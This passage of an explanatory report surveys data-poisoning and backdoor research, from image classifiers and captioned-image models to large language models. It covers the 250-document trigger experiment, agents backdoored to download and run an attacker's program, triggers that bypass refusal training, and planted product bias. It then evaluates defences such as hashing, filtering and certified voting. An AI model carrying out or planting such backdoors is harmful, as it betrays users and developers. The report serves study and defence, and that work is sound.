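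Khan and Abusaqer's work shows that control of the training isn't necessary for simple models. They added a white square of 3 × 3 pixels to some of the training images and relabelled those images as class 0, without adjusting the training. With a poisoning rate of 5%, or 400 images, the trigger already worked on at least 96.7% of the test images. The following table compares this attack with label flipping at a rate of 20%:

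| Data and model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after label flipping | Accuracy after backdoor | Attack success rate of backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, logistic regression | 90.1% | 83.0% | 89.8% | 98.8% |
| Digits, linear SVM | 84.0% | 79.1% | 82.9% | 99.6% |
| Digits, random forest | 94.8% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 100% |
| Clothing, logistic regression | 83.0% | 78.0% | 82.0% | 98.7% |
| Clothing, linear SVM | 76.7% | 70.7% | 73.4% | 99.4% |
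| Clothing, random forest | 84.6% | 84.4% | 84.5% | 100% |

The random forest resisted label flipping best but was the easiest to backdoor. This is probably because random label errors form no consistent pattern, whereas every image with the white square supports the same false rule.

### Why test accuracy does not reveal a backdoor

A normal test set contains no trigger, so two models that give the same answers on normal images get the same score, even if one gives the attacker's answer whenever the trigger appears. Adding more normal images would make the score more precise but would not reveal the difference.

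Taking the test set from the same contaminated data doesn't reveal the backdoor. Some test images may then contain the trigger, but they also have the attacker's label, so the test counts the backdoored answer as correct.

The builder could add triggers to the test images, but would have to guess what the trigger looks like. Even if the builder knew it was a 3 × 3 patch of black and white pixels in a 28 × 28 image, there would be 512 possible patterns and 676 positions, or about 346,000 combinations. Real triggers can have any size, colour or shape, so defenders also look for traces of the attack in the training data or inside the model.

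### Feature collision

The backdoors described so far depend on wrong labels, which a careful reviewer could notice. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) developed feature collision, a targeted attack that needs neither wrong labels nor a trigger.

Suppose the attacker wants a model to mistake a certain photograph of a fish for a dog. The fish photograph is the target, t. The attacker takes an ordinary photograph of a dog, the base b, and changes it slightly to produce the poisoned image p:

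> p = the x that minimises ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here f(x) is the list of numbers that the network's feature extractor produces for image x. The first term measures how far x's features are from the target's, so minimising it makes the rest of the network process the poisoned image much as it would the fish. The second term measures the difference in pixels between x and the base, and keeps the image looking like a dog to a person. β sets the balance between the two. If it is too large, the image barely changes and its features stay far from the target's, and if it is too small, a person may notice the alteration.

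To find p, the attacker starts from the base and alternates between two small steps. One changes the pixels to bring the features closer to the target's, and the other moves the pixels back towards the base.

A human labeller sees a dog and labels the poisoned image "dog", but the network's features place it among the fish. Training therefore moves the classifier's boundary to put this image on the dog side. The target, a fish image with almost the same features, usually ends up on the dog side as well.

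The researchers tested this on InceptionV3, a pre-trained network, by training only its last layer on 900 photographs of dogs and 900 of fish. They ran the experiment 1,099 times, each time with a different target and one poisoned image. The attack worked every time, and average accuracy on other images fell by only 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%.

The attack succeeded every time largely because of the experimental setup. The last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and was trained on only 1,801 examples, so it could fit every example exactly, including the poisoned one. Shafahi and colleagues say that 100% success isn't generally possible when builders adapt a pre-trained model. The attacker also knew the feature extractor, which is plausible if the victim uses a popular public model, but did not need to know the victim's training data.

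A single poisoned image failed when the researchers retrained all the layers of a smaller network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network changed its early layers so that the poisoned image had the features of its own class again, while the boundary and the target stayed where they were.

To prevent this separation, the researchers blended a faint copy of the target into many different base images:

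> new base = γ × target + (1 − γ) × old base

With the blending weight γ at 0.3 and 50 poisoned images, the attack made the network mistake a chosen bird for a dog about 60% of the time. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2024) write in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* that feature collision fails if the victim updates the feature extractor. That holds for a single poisoned image. The blended version is only a partial exception, because the network in this test began with pre-trained weights.

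### Poisoned captions

Some models learn from images and their captions instead of a fixed set of labels. One network turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and another does the same for text. Training moves the embeddings of an image and its caption closer together and those of unrelated images and captions further apart. To classify a new image, the model compares its embedding with those of descriptions such as "a photo of a cat" and picks the closest. CLIP, released by OpenAI in 2021, is the best-known model of this kind.

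*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) showed that very few altered examples can poison a contrastive model, which learns to match images with captions. To make the model label a chosen photograph "basketball", the attacker adds copies of the photograph to the training data with various captions that mention basketball. The model could learn each false pair by changing the embedding of either the image or the caption. Varying the captions makes it simpler to change the embedding of the one image they share.

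The researchers trained 32 models on a dataset of 3 million image-caption pairs. With three poisoned pairs (0.0001% of the data), the model picked the attacker's label from 1,000 possible labels for the chosen photograph 40% of the time. In a dataset of 15 million pairs, 15 poisoned pairs worked 20% of the time. The attack relies on the model memorising a particular photograph, so the attacker must know which picture the model will later be given.

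To create a backdoor, the attacker puts the same small patch on many different images and pairs them with captions about the desired label. This worked in about half the attempts with 300 poisoned pairs, or 0.01% of the data. None of the poisoned models was significantly less accurate on normal images.

The patch also changed the embeddings. Two unrelated images normally have a similarity of about 0.1 on the researchers' scale, but two images with the patch had a similarity of 0.78. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026), a review, argues that defences therefore need to examine embeddings as well as labels. A new classifier built on the image network may inherit the backdoor. However, Carlini and Terzis found that the backdoor could work in the original model and fail in the new classifier, and they could not explain why.

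### Image generators

According to *Backdoors in Conditional Diffusion* (2025), an earlier attack called Nightshade could make an image generator misinterpret a prompt by using a small number of correctly labelled images with imperceptible changes. *Silent Branding Attack* (2025) describes poisoned images that make a generator add a particular logo to its pictures, even when the prompt contains no trigger.

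Mohus, Li and Yang (2025), in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, change how often two features appear together. Suppose a dataset has 100 portraits, divided equally among the four combinations of smiling or not smiling and glasses or no glasses. The attacker alters 20 of them:

| | Glasses | No glasses |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 25 → 35 | 25 → 15 |
| Not smiling | 25 → 15 | 25 → 35 |

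In the altered portraits, half the people still smile and half still wear glasses, so counting either feature alone would not reveal the change. But 70% of those with glasses now smile, up from 50%, and the correlation between the features has risen from 0 to 0.4. A generator trained on these portraits may learn the false association and pass it on to any model trained on its output.

Mohus and colleagues report that the attack worked on two image generators, with no visible loss of quality. The attacker knew the dataset but not the model or how it was trained. However, this attack shifts an average, much like the planted record in the fraud filter, and a larger dataset requires more altered images. In the portrait example, altering 2% of the images would raise the correlation only to 0.04.

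*Backdoors in Conditional Diffusion* states that all earlier backdoors in generative models required some control over training or its paired data. The paper assumes a weaker attacker, who controls a small part of the training data and has no access to the training process or the model's design. This attacker adds a trigger to the input that guides the generator and pairs that input with an image they choose.

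### What the attacker needs to know

The main objection to much of this research is that it assumes the attacker knows too much about the victim's model and training. Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, pointed out that earlier clean-label attacks had worked only when the attacker had complete knowledge of the victim's model. Their convex polytope method surrounds the target's features with those of several poisoned images, in the hope that they will also surround it in a model the attacker does not know.

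In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) tested this method and three others under common conditions, with 100 trials for each result. When they reproduced the original settings, feature collision succeeded 92% of the time and convex polytope 88%. They then changed one condition at a time. When they used a standard training method and randomly flipped and cropped the training images, as builders routinely do, success fell to 51% for feature collision and 19% for convex polytope. Both fell below 20% against networks whose design the attacker did not know.

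Feature collision also depended on the exact target image. Flipping the target horizontally reduced the attack's success rate to 7%. This is a serious limitation for an attacker who wants a camera to misidentify a real car, because the car will look different in every picture. Some of the supposedly clean images were also visibly distorted, including one of a cat that was no longer recognisable.

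The researchers then built a benchmark that set stricter limits on visible changes and included two newer methods, bullseye polytope and Witches' Brew. Bullseye polytope refines convex polytope. Witches' Brew designs poison so that training on it pushes the parameters in the same direction as training on the mislabelled target would. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded. In the first two columns for each dataset, the victim trains only the last layer of a pre-trained model.

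| Attack | CIFAR-10, known model | CIFAR-10, unknown model | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, known model | TinyImageNet, unknown model | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22.0 | 7.0 | 1.3 | 49.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Convex polytope | 33.0 | 7.0 | 0.7 | 14.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Bullseye polytope | 85.0 | 8.5 | 2.3 | 100.0 | 10.5 | 44.0 |
| Witches' Brew | Not tested | Not tested | 26.0 | Not tested | Not tested | 32.0 |
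| Clean-label backdoor | 5.0 | 6.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10.0 | 9.5 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

No attack succeeded more than 10.5% of the time against an unknown pre-trained model. Training from scratch also stopped most attacks, but Witches' Brew still worked in about a quarter to a third of the trials. The results on TinyImageNet, a larger set of small photographs, are less informative about attacks on unknown models because the attacker knew the design of the model trained from scratch. Researchers still use these methods to test defences, and *SAGE* (2026) includes feature collision, bullseye polytope and the technique behind Witches' Brew.

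The objection is much weaker for attackers who can add wrong labels or captions. Cinà and colleagues' 2024 overview notes that a simple backdoor like the road-sign one requires almost no knowledge of the victim's model. Khan and Abusaqer used the same white square successfully against three kinds of classifier, and Carlini and Terzis chose captions for their backdoor by searching the training data for a word. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* describes attackers who manipulate a recommendation system with false user activity without ever seeing its algorithm. An attacker who can't add false labels has to make subtler changes to the data, and their effect depends much more on the victim's model and training.

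Schwarzschild and colleagues also questioned the usual practice of measuring an attacker's resources by the percentage of training data poisoned. When they kept that percentage at 1% and changed the size of the dataset, the attacks' success rates changed without any consistent pattern. Results from two experiments with the same poisoning rate may therefore not be comparable.

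## How much poisoned text does a large language model need?

The amount of poisoned text needed depends on what the attacker wants the model to do. In an experiment published in October 2025, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish after a trigger. A year later, other researchers tried to make models run a harmful command. They never succeeded with 250 documents, and their best result took about 500,000.

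### A share of the data or a number of documents?

Researchers who studied the poisoning of pre-training data used to assume that the attacker controlled a fixed share of it. If a backdoor requires a share s of T training tokens, and each poisoned document has ℓ tokens, then:

> documents needed = s × T ÷ ℓ

If a backdoor requires a fixed share of the training data, a larger dataset protects the model, because an attacker has to plant twice as many documents when the dataset doubles. A larger dataset gives no protection if the backdoor requires a fixed number of documents, and it may even help the attacker, since the builder has to collect text from more places.

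Early experiments couldn't show whether an attack's success depends on the share of poisoned text in the training data or on the total amount. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained language models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on poisoned data, then fine-tuned them as chatbots. Every model learned from 100 billion tokens, so doubling the share of poisoned text would also double the amount. Most of the attacks used a share of 0.1%, or 100 million tokens. For a backdoor that produces gibberish, the researchers also tried smaller amounts, and 0.001% (a million tokens) still had a clear effect.

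### The 250-document experiment

Alexandra Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested the two views by increasing the amount of training data with model size. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio commonly used to get the best performance from a given amount of computation. They also trained the two smallest models on half and double that amount of data.

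Souly and colleagues put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the data and trained every combination three times from different random starting points, for 72 models in all. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a long run of random tokens. Researchers call a backdoor that produces gibberish a denial-of-service attack, because the model is useless whenever the trigger appears. The team chose this attack because they could measure it during pre-training, without first turning the model into a chatbot.

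They measured success by perplexity, which indicates how unpredictable a text is. For a text of N tokens:

> perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p(token, given the tokens before it))

If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Gibberish has a high perplexity because few of its tokens are predictable from the ones before. The researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. They judged that an increase of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably damaged.

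With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 for every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed. The largest model had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, which made no visible difference. Models of different sizes also developed the backdoor at a similar stage of training, after seeing about the same number of poisoned documents.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The table shows how small a share of the dataset this becomes as the dataset grows, and how many such documents an attacker would need to keep the share at 0.1%.

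| Model | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents in a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

For the largest model, the difference between the two views is the difference between 250 documents and 155,000.

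One likely reason is that clean text doesn't contain the trigger, so it does little to weaken the backdoor, as with the image backdoors described earlier. Larger models also learn more from each example, which may offset any dilution.

Damage to a model's general quality seems to follow a different rule. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, planted no backdoor. They corrupted a larger share of the training tokens and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. If ε is the poisoned share, their results roughly fit this formula:

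> (perplexity of poisoned model ÷ perplexity of clean model) − 1 ≈ C × ε^a

C and a are constants fitted to the results, and both changed with the size of the model and the length of training. The researchers also proved that under standard smoothness assumptions a should generally equal 2, in which case cutting the share to a tenth would cut the damage to a hundredth. Their fitted values were not whole numbers, and most of the paper is an attempt to explain why. The researchers didn't vary the number and the share separately. Still, a formula based on share makes sense here, because clean text directly counteracts this kind of damage.

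### Other backdoors and fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues repeated the comparison with a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. To save computation, they started with a copy of Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters, saved halfway through its original training, and continued training it on poisoned data. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%. At every rate, the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on.

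A model processes its training data in batches and updates its parameters after each one. When a batch contained many poisoned examples, the model needed more of them in total to learn the backdoor, perhaps because learning it takes a certain number of separate updates. This would rarely matter to an attacker whose documents are scattered through a huge dataset.

The researchers also poisoned fine-tuning data, this time with a more dangerous goal. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chatbot from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the request contained a trigger. The amount of clean data ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and had little influence on the result. They summarised the results with a fitted formula, in which n is the total number of examples and β the number of poisoned ones:

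> attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

According to this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The dataset is 100 times larger, but the attacker needs only about four more examples, so the poisoning rate falls from 3% to 0.034%. The researchers warn that other formulas would fit about as well.

The researchers got a similar result with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through the company's public service to switch to German. The attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% success, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The number did depend on the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. When the researchers cut the learning rate to a sixteenth of its earlier value, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success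 rose from 20 to 90. "Near-constant" therefore applies when the dataset grows and the training method stays the same. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's settings can't work out the number in advance.

### What later training removes

The 250-document experiment stopped before the fine-tuning and preference training that developers usually do before releasing a model. The paper states that the experiment did not demonstrate an attack that persists through realistic later training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites the experiment as evidence that the behaviour survives fine-tuning, which the original paper doesn't claim.

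Souly and colleagues tested the German backdoor in several simpler ways, and all of them weakened it. Further pre-training on clean text slowly reduced its success rate, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They then fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 examples in which the user asks a question in German and the model answers in English, and the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut it to below 30%.

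This was an easy test for the defender, because the examples taught the model the opposite of what the backdoor did. A developer who doesn't know whether a backdoor exists or what it does may have no such examples. But ordinary clean data also helped. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards removed nearly all of the effect.

The 2024 experiment gives better evidence on persistence, because Zhang and colleagues put every model through a standard sequence of later training, using conversations chosen for helpfulness and safety. They tested four kinds of poison, each making up 0.1% of the pre-training data:

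| What the poison should make the model do | Needs a trigger | Result after later training |
|---|---|---|
| Produce gibberish | Yes | Persisted, in up to 100% of responses |
| Repeat the private text in its prompt | Yes | Persisted, and was stronger in larger models |
| Comply with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable loss of safety |
| Favour a certain product or a false fact | No | Persisted as a consistent bias |

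The attack on the model's safety training, which would worry developers most, was the only one that failed. It still had some effect, as the poisoned models often produced incoherent text when the trigger appeared. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, trained on only about 5% of the full dataset, may have been too weak to learn a complicated behaviour. A more capable model might learn it, but their results don't show that.

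Souly and colleagues needed only a few dozen examples to backdoor Llama for the same purpose, but their attacker could poison the fine-tuning data directly. For this kind of backdoor, access to a later stage of training seems to matter more than the amount of poison. Fine-tuning data is harder for an outsider to reach, though, because companies often choose it by hand and keep it private.

### A harmful action needs far more

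Gibberish is easy for a model to learn, since any nonsense will do. Hu and colleagues tested a backdoor with a more precise aim, making an agent run a command that downloads and executes the attacker's program. They trained models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters from scratch and turned them into agents that type commands into a computer. All later training used clean data and included practice at real computer tasks.

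The main experiment poisoned 0.1% of 100 billion tokens. The researchers tested each agent on about 1,000 prompts, tried every prompt 32 times, and counted the attack as successful on a prompt if the harmful command appeared in at least one try. When the trigger was an ordinary kind of file path, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts for the largest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 13.1% for the smallest. The largest model produced the command in about half of individual tries. When the trigger was a rare string of characters placed in the surrounding text, the attack succeeded on only 10.5% of prompts for the largest model, which produced the command in 1.8% of individual tries.

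Later training did not remove this backdoor. In the largest model, the success rate with the file path averaged 30% after pre-training and rose to 92% after the first round of fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues explain that the model hadn't yet learned the conversation format used in the tests. Clean fine-tuning taught it that format, so it could then produce the command in a conversation. The poisoned models were as capable as clean ones on ordinary tasks and almost never produced the command without the trigger.

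The researchers also tried smaller doses, with one training run for each:

| Model | Trigger | Poisoned documents | Share of the data | Prompts with a success in 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | Either | 250 | 0.0003% | 0% |
| 1.7 billion | Either | 250 | 0.0001% | 0% |
| 4 billion | File path | 250 | 0.00005% | 0% |
| 4 billion | Rare string | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 0.6 billion | Rare string | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
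| 1.7 billion | Rare string | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | Rare string | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |

The comparison with the gibberish experiment isn't quite fair because these documents were much shorter. At around 200 tokens each, 250 of them contained about 50,000 tokens, compared with 420,000 in the gibberish experiment. The run with 2,500 documents is the closest match by volume of text, and it produced the harmful command in only 0.07% of single tries. With that much text, an attacker could reliably get gibberish, at least before later training.

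The three runs with 50,000 documents gave 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%, which doesn't fit a constant number. The results don't fit a constant share either, because the highest share gave the lowest result. Chance could explain much of this, since three runs of the middle model with the rare string at the full dose ranged from 0.3% to 9.4%. Nobody can tell from these single runs whether the dose needed for a harmful action stays constant as the dataset grows.

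The wording of the poison also mattered. Hu and colleagues compared two ways of writing the documents at the same 0.1% share, and the largest model's success rate with the file path was 92.7% for one and 3.2% for the other. Any estimate of how much poison an attack needs therefore applies only to the kind of document tested, and a better design could lower the amount.

### False claims and preferences

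An attacker may also want to change what a model tells everyone, without a trigger. In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber and colleagues replaced a very small share of a public training dataset with medical misinformation. Models trained on the altered dataset made harmful medical errors more often than clean models, yet did about as well on standard medical tests.

Their screening method examines the model's answers instead of its training data. It picks out the medical relationships in an answer, such as that between a drug and the disease it supposedly treats, and looks for them in a knowledge graph, a database of accepted medical relationships. If a relationship is missing from the graph, the method flags the answer. This works the same way for planted falsehoods and ordinary mistakes. However, the method depends on a complete and up-to-date graph, and it is harder to apply to subjects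 without such a database.

Graf and colleagues, who estimated how many planted comments reach a training dataset, also measured how such comments affect a model. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data containing planted text that favoured one of two competing companies, then checked how often each model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring that company. Poisoning 0.1% of the training data raised this rate by 18 to 21 percentage points at every model size.

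Fine-tuning on clean conversations removed most of the effect, especially in larger models. The increase shrank from 18.6 points to 7.4 in the smallest model and from 19.0 to 2.6 in the largest. Hu and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with larger models keeping more of the poisoned behavior. A possible explanation is that clean fine-tuning never activates a backdoor's trigger and so does not train the model to change its response to it, whereas a general preference can shift whenever the model learns to answer questions differently. Neither team tested this, and their models, data and later training also differed.

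The bias persisted more strongly in Zhang and colleagues' models, which had up to 7 billion parameters and were trained on a different kind of poisoned text, written as conversations between a user and an assistant. But Graf and colleagues' figures above come from text in a similar format, so format alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

Graf and colleagues' results at lower doses fit the idea that the amount of poisoned text matters, not just its share of the training data. Before fine-tuning, a share of 0.001% raised the preference by 3.0 points in the smallest model and by 11.2 in the largest. The largest model had 20 times as much training data, so the same share gave it 20 times as much poisoned text. The results don't prove that the amount matters, because the models also differed in size.

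### Can 250 documents permanently corrupt any model?

In the October 2025 experiment, the corrupted models produced gibberish after a trigger. Nobody has shown that the corruption is permanent, though people often shorten the result to a claim that 250 documents can permanently corrupt any language model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also notes that the experiment did not involve stealing data or reading an agent's memory.

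The word "any" is also a stretch. The largest model in the experiment had 13 billion parameters. The NIST estimate mentioned earlier, for a model with 520 billion parameters, assumes 11 trillion training tokens:

> 420,000 ÷ 11,000,000,000,000 ≈ 0.000004%

That dataset is about 42 times as large as the largest one Souly and colleagues used. Their results barely changed over a 20-fold increase in data, which is a good reason to expect the same pattern in somewhat larger datasets. The results are much weaker evidence about today's largest models, whose developers may also filter their data and train in stages that the experiment didn't include. Hu and colleagues point out that developers now often add an intermediate stage with a larger proportion of high-quality data, and that the effect of this stage on poison is unknown.

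The figure of 250 also refers to documents in the final training set, and most planted comments don't reach it. Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker would have to try planting comments on 100,000 to a million pages, a range that allows for a lower survival rate than they measured.

The poison that works in the smallest amount is also the easiest to filter out. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a perplexity filter might detect random text. Well-written false claims are more likely to get through, but fine-tuning then removed most of their influence in Graf and colleagues' experiment. Judging by the headline number alone therefore underestimates how hard it is to plant poison that both survives filtering and persists in the model.

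Larger doses may also be less practical than they first appeared. Zhang and colleagues argued that an attacker could reach 0.1% through Wikipedia alone. They took the estimate that 6.5% of Wikipedia could be poisoned and multiplied it by Wikipedia's 4.3% share of their dataset to get about 0.27%. As explained earlier, the 6.5% estimate was unrealistic for a single attacker. Wikipedia also makes up only 0.067% of documents in the newer Dolma 3 dataset, so the same calculation gives about 0.004%. The two results aren't strictly comparable, since one is a share of tokens and the other a share of documents, but the drop is large. An attacker who needs to poison 0.1% of a modern dataset would have to reach well beyond Wikipedia.

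### Traits passed on through unrelated data

In all of these experiments, a careful reader could in principle have noticed something in the poisoned text. Cloud and colleagues (2025) described an effect they called subliminal learning, in which the training data appears unrelated to what the model learns from it.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a later paper that questions how general the effect is, describes the method Cloud and colleagues used. They give a "teacher" model a trait, for instance by instructing it to be obsessed with cats, and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tune a "student" model on those numbers. The numbers never mention cats, but the student sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal and may answer with a pun about purring. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and also reported it in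 a smaller public model, Qwen2.5-7B. Another team found it in Google's Gemma-3-4B.

Cloud and colleagues did not observe the effect when the teacher and student came from different base models. Two copies of the same model start with the same parameters, and giving the teacher the trait changes its parameters slightly. When the student learns to imitate the teacher's output, even if that output is only numbers, its parameters tend to move in the same direction. The same numbers would not move a model with different starting parameters that way.

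The effect may also depend on the fine-tuning method. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a popular method that saves compute by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the model's original ones unchanged. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, as its title indicates. OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning service, so outsiders can't check whether the results on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 depend on LoRA.

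An attacker using subliminal learning would need to get text from an altered copy of the victim's base model into the victim's training data. That is plausible if the victim fine-tunes a popular public model on synthetic data that a stranger generated with the same model. It is much less plausible if the victim is a company that trains its own model from scratch and keeps the parameters private. The attacker would also have less control than with a backdoor, since the victim's model would only sometimes pick up the trait. But reading the data would not reveal the attack, because a list of numbers from the altered model looks like any other list of numbers.

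## Can poisoned data be kept out, or found afterwards?

A builder can reliably keep out files altered after a trustworthy person recorded their contents. For other poisoned data, the builder has to rely on methods that miss some attacks and often flag more clean data than poisoned. Cina and colleagues note that most defences work against only one kind of attack. They group defences by whether the builder applies them before, during or after training. The stage limits who can use a defence, since a company that downloads a finished model, for example, has no training data to filter.

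### Records, hashes and access

A provenance record shows where each item came from, when the builder collected it and who has changed it since. It can't show whether an item is poisoned, but if a source later turns out to be bad, the builder can find and remove everything that came from it.

A cryptographic hash changes completely if even one pixel of an image changes, and with a modern hash function nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. Whether a hash check catches an attack depends on when the poison got in and who published the hash:

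| What happens | Does a hash check notice? |
|---|---|
| The buyer of an expired domain replaces an image | Yes, if the curator hashed the original |
| A mirror hosts an altered copy of a dataset | Yes, if the hash comes from somewhere else |
| Someone takes over a maintainer's account and replaces both the file and its hash | No |
| A vandal edits an article just before a snapshot | No, because the hash matches the vandalised text |
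| A labeller gives false labels before the dataset's release | No |
| A website resizes a harmless image | Yes, but it is a false alarm |

False alarms can remove a lot of usable data. Carlini and colleagues' count of changed images in LAION-400M implies that a strict check would have discarded roughly 43% of the dataset within months, mostly because of harmless changes.

An attacker who knows about the hashes has to poison the data before the curator computes them. Delaying a snapshot, as described earlier, makes this harder.

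Cina and colleagues also recommend ordinary security measures. Only trusted people should be able to change training data, and a log should record every change, so that a team that finds one malicious user can review everything that person changed. They also suggest collecting data at varying times, which would weaken frontrunning attacks, and from varying places.

### Filtering the data before training

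Deduplication removes copies and near-copies. It would stop a crude version of the "basketball" attack on captioned images, which needs several copies of one photograph in the data. It is less useful against the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment, which had little in common except the trigger. An attacker who expects deduplication can reword each copy.

Outlier filters remove examples that differ greatly from others with the same label. In the fraud filter described earlier, a planted record with a score of 14 raised the threshold from 5 to 6.5. Suppose the bank now rejects any "legitimate" record above 6. The attacker can still reach the same threshold by planting nine records at 6:

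> legitimate average = (1 + 2 + 3 + 9 × 6) ÷ 12 = 5
>
> threshold = (5 + 8) ÷ 2 = 6.5

Cina and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between strength and stealth, since poisoned data that looks more normal has less effect. An outlier filter therefore makes an attack harder but does not rule it out, as the film-review experiment described earlier also shows.

A related filter, deep k-NN, compares an example's label with those of its nearest neighbours in a network's feature space. It was designed for attacks such as feature collision, where a picture labelled "dog" has the features of a fish. *SAGE*, a 2026 paper on cleaning training data, treats it as a strong method against clean-label attacks but says it offers no advantage when the attacker can also change labels.

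Many other defences compare the data with a small set of examples that the builder trusts. Some need 100 trusted images, others need 1,000, and De-Pois by default uses 20% of the training data, which is 10,000 images in CIFAR-10. Such sets are hard to verify. *SAGE* cites an experiment in which 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 attacks and missed more than 86% of the poisoned images that had altered features but correct labels. The same research found that five defences of this kind failed when less than 1% of the trusted set was poisoned. One of them performed worse than guessing when a single image among 100 was poisoned.

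*SAGE* instead uses a small set that contains both clean and poisoned examples, each already identified by an expert. A network trained on a separate dataset turns every image into a list of numbers, and the method scores a new image x by its similarity to the verified examples:

> poison score of x = Σ w(x, v) over the verified poisons ÷ Σ w(x, v) over all verified examples
>
> where w(x, v) = exp(τ × similarity of x and v)

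A larger τ gives more weight to the closest examples. In tests on CIFAR-10 with three attacks that need no trigger, the method found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images, and the attacks then succeeded at most 5% of the time. It discarded less than 2% of the 50,000 training images, so it wrongly discarded at most about 1% of the clean ones.

But the builder must already have found some poison, so this method is better suited to cleaning up after a known attack than to discovering one. An attacker could also mix several kinds of poison, and the verified examples might then represent only some of them.

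### What a 1% false-alarm rate means

A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds low, but poisoned documents can be extremely rare. Suppose a billion documents contain 250 poisoned ones, and a filter catches all 250 but also flags 1% of the clean documents:

> false alarms = 1% × 999,999,750 ≈ 10,000,000
>
> poisoned share of flagged documents = 250 ÷ 10,000,250 ≈ 0.0025%, or 1 in 40,000

One person spending a minute on each document would need more than 80 years of full-time work to read everything the filter flagged. The false-alarm rate would have to be about one in four million for even half the flagged documents to be poisoned.

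The builder could delete all the flagged documents without reading them. That would remove only 1% of the data, which may be acceptable, and it would stop the attack even if the filter missed some of the poison. In the gibberish experiment, 100 poisoned documents were too few for the attack to work, so a filter that caught more than 60% of the 250 would have prevented it. But an attacker who knows the filter catches 60% can plant 625 documents and expect 250 to survive. Deleting the documents unread also leaves the builder without evidence of an attack to report.

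### Limiting the influence of each example

Another defence tests how each example affects the model. The builder trains one model with a new example and one without it, compares their accuracy on trusted data, and rejects the example if it lowers accuracy. Researchers call this "reject on negative impact". It is useful against attacks that aim to make the whole model worse, but a backdoor would pass it, as it passes other accuracy tests. Training two models for each example also takes far too much computation for a large dataset, although a small team could test whole batches.

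A less demanding method limits how far any one example can move the model's parameters during training. Cina and colleagues explain that poisoned examples tend to cause unusually large changes, and that the method was originally developed to protect privacy. Unusual but genuine examples can also cause large changes, so the limit may prevent the model from learning from them properly.

A certified defence gives a mathematical guarantee that holds however much the attacker knows. For example, a builder can divide the training data into 100 separate parts, using a fixed rule based on each item's content, then train a model on each part and let the models vote. Each planted example can then affect only one model. Suppose 60 models vote "dog" and 40 vote "fish":

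> lead = 60 − 40 = 20 votes
>
> largest change from n planted examples = 2n votes

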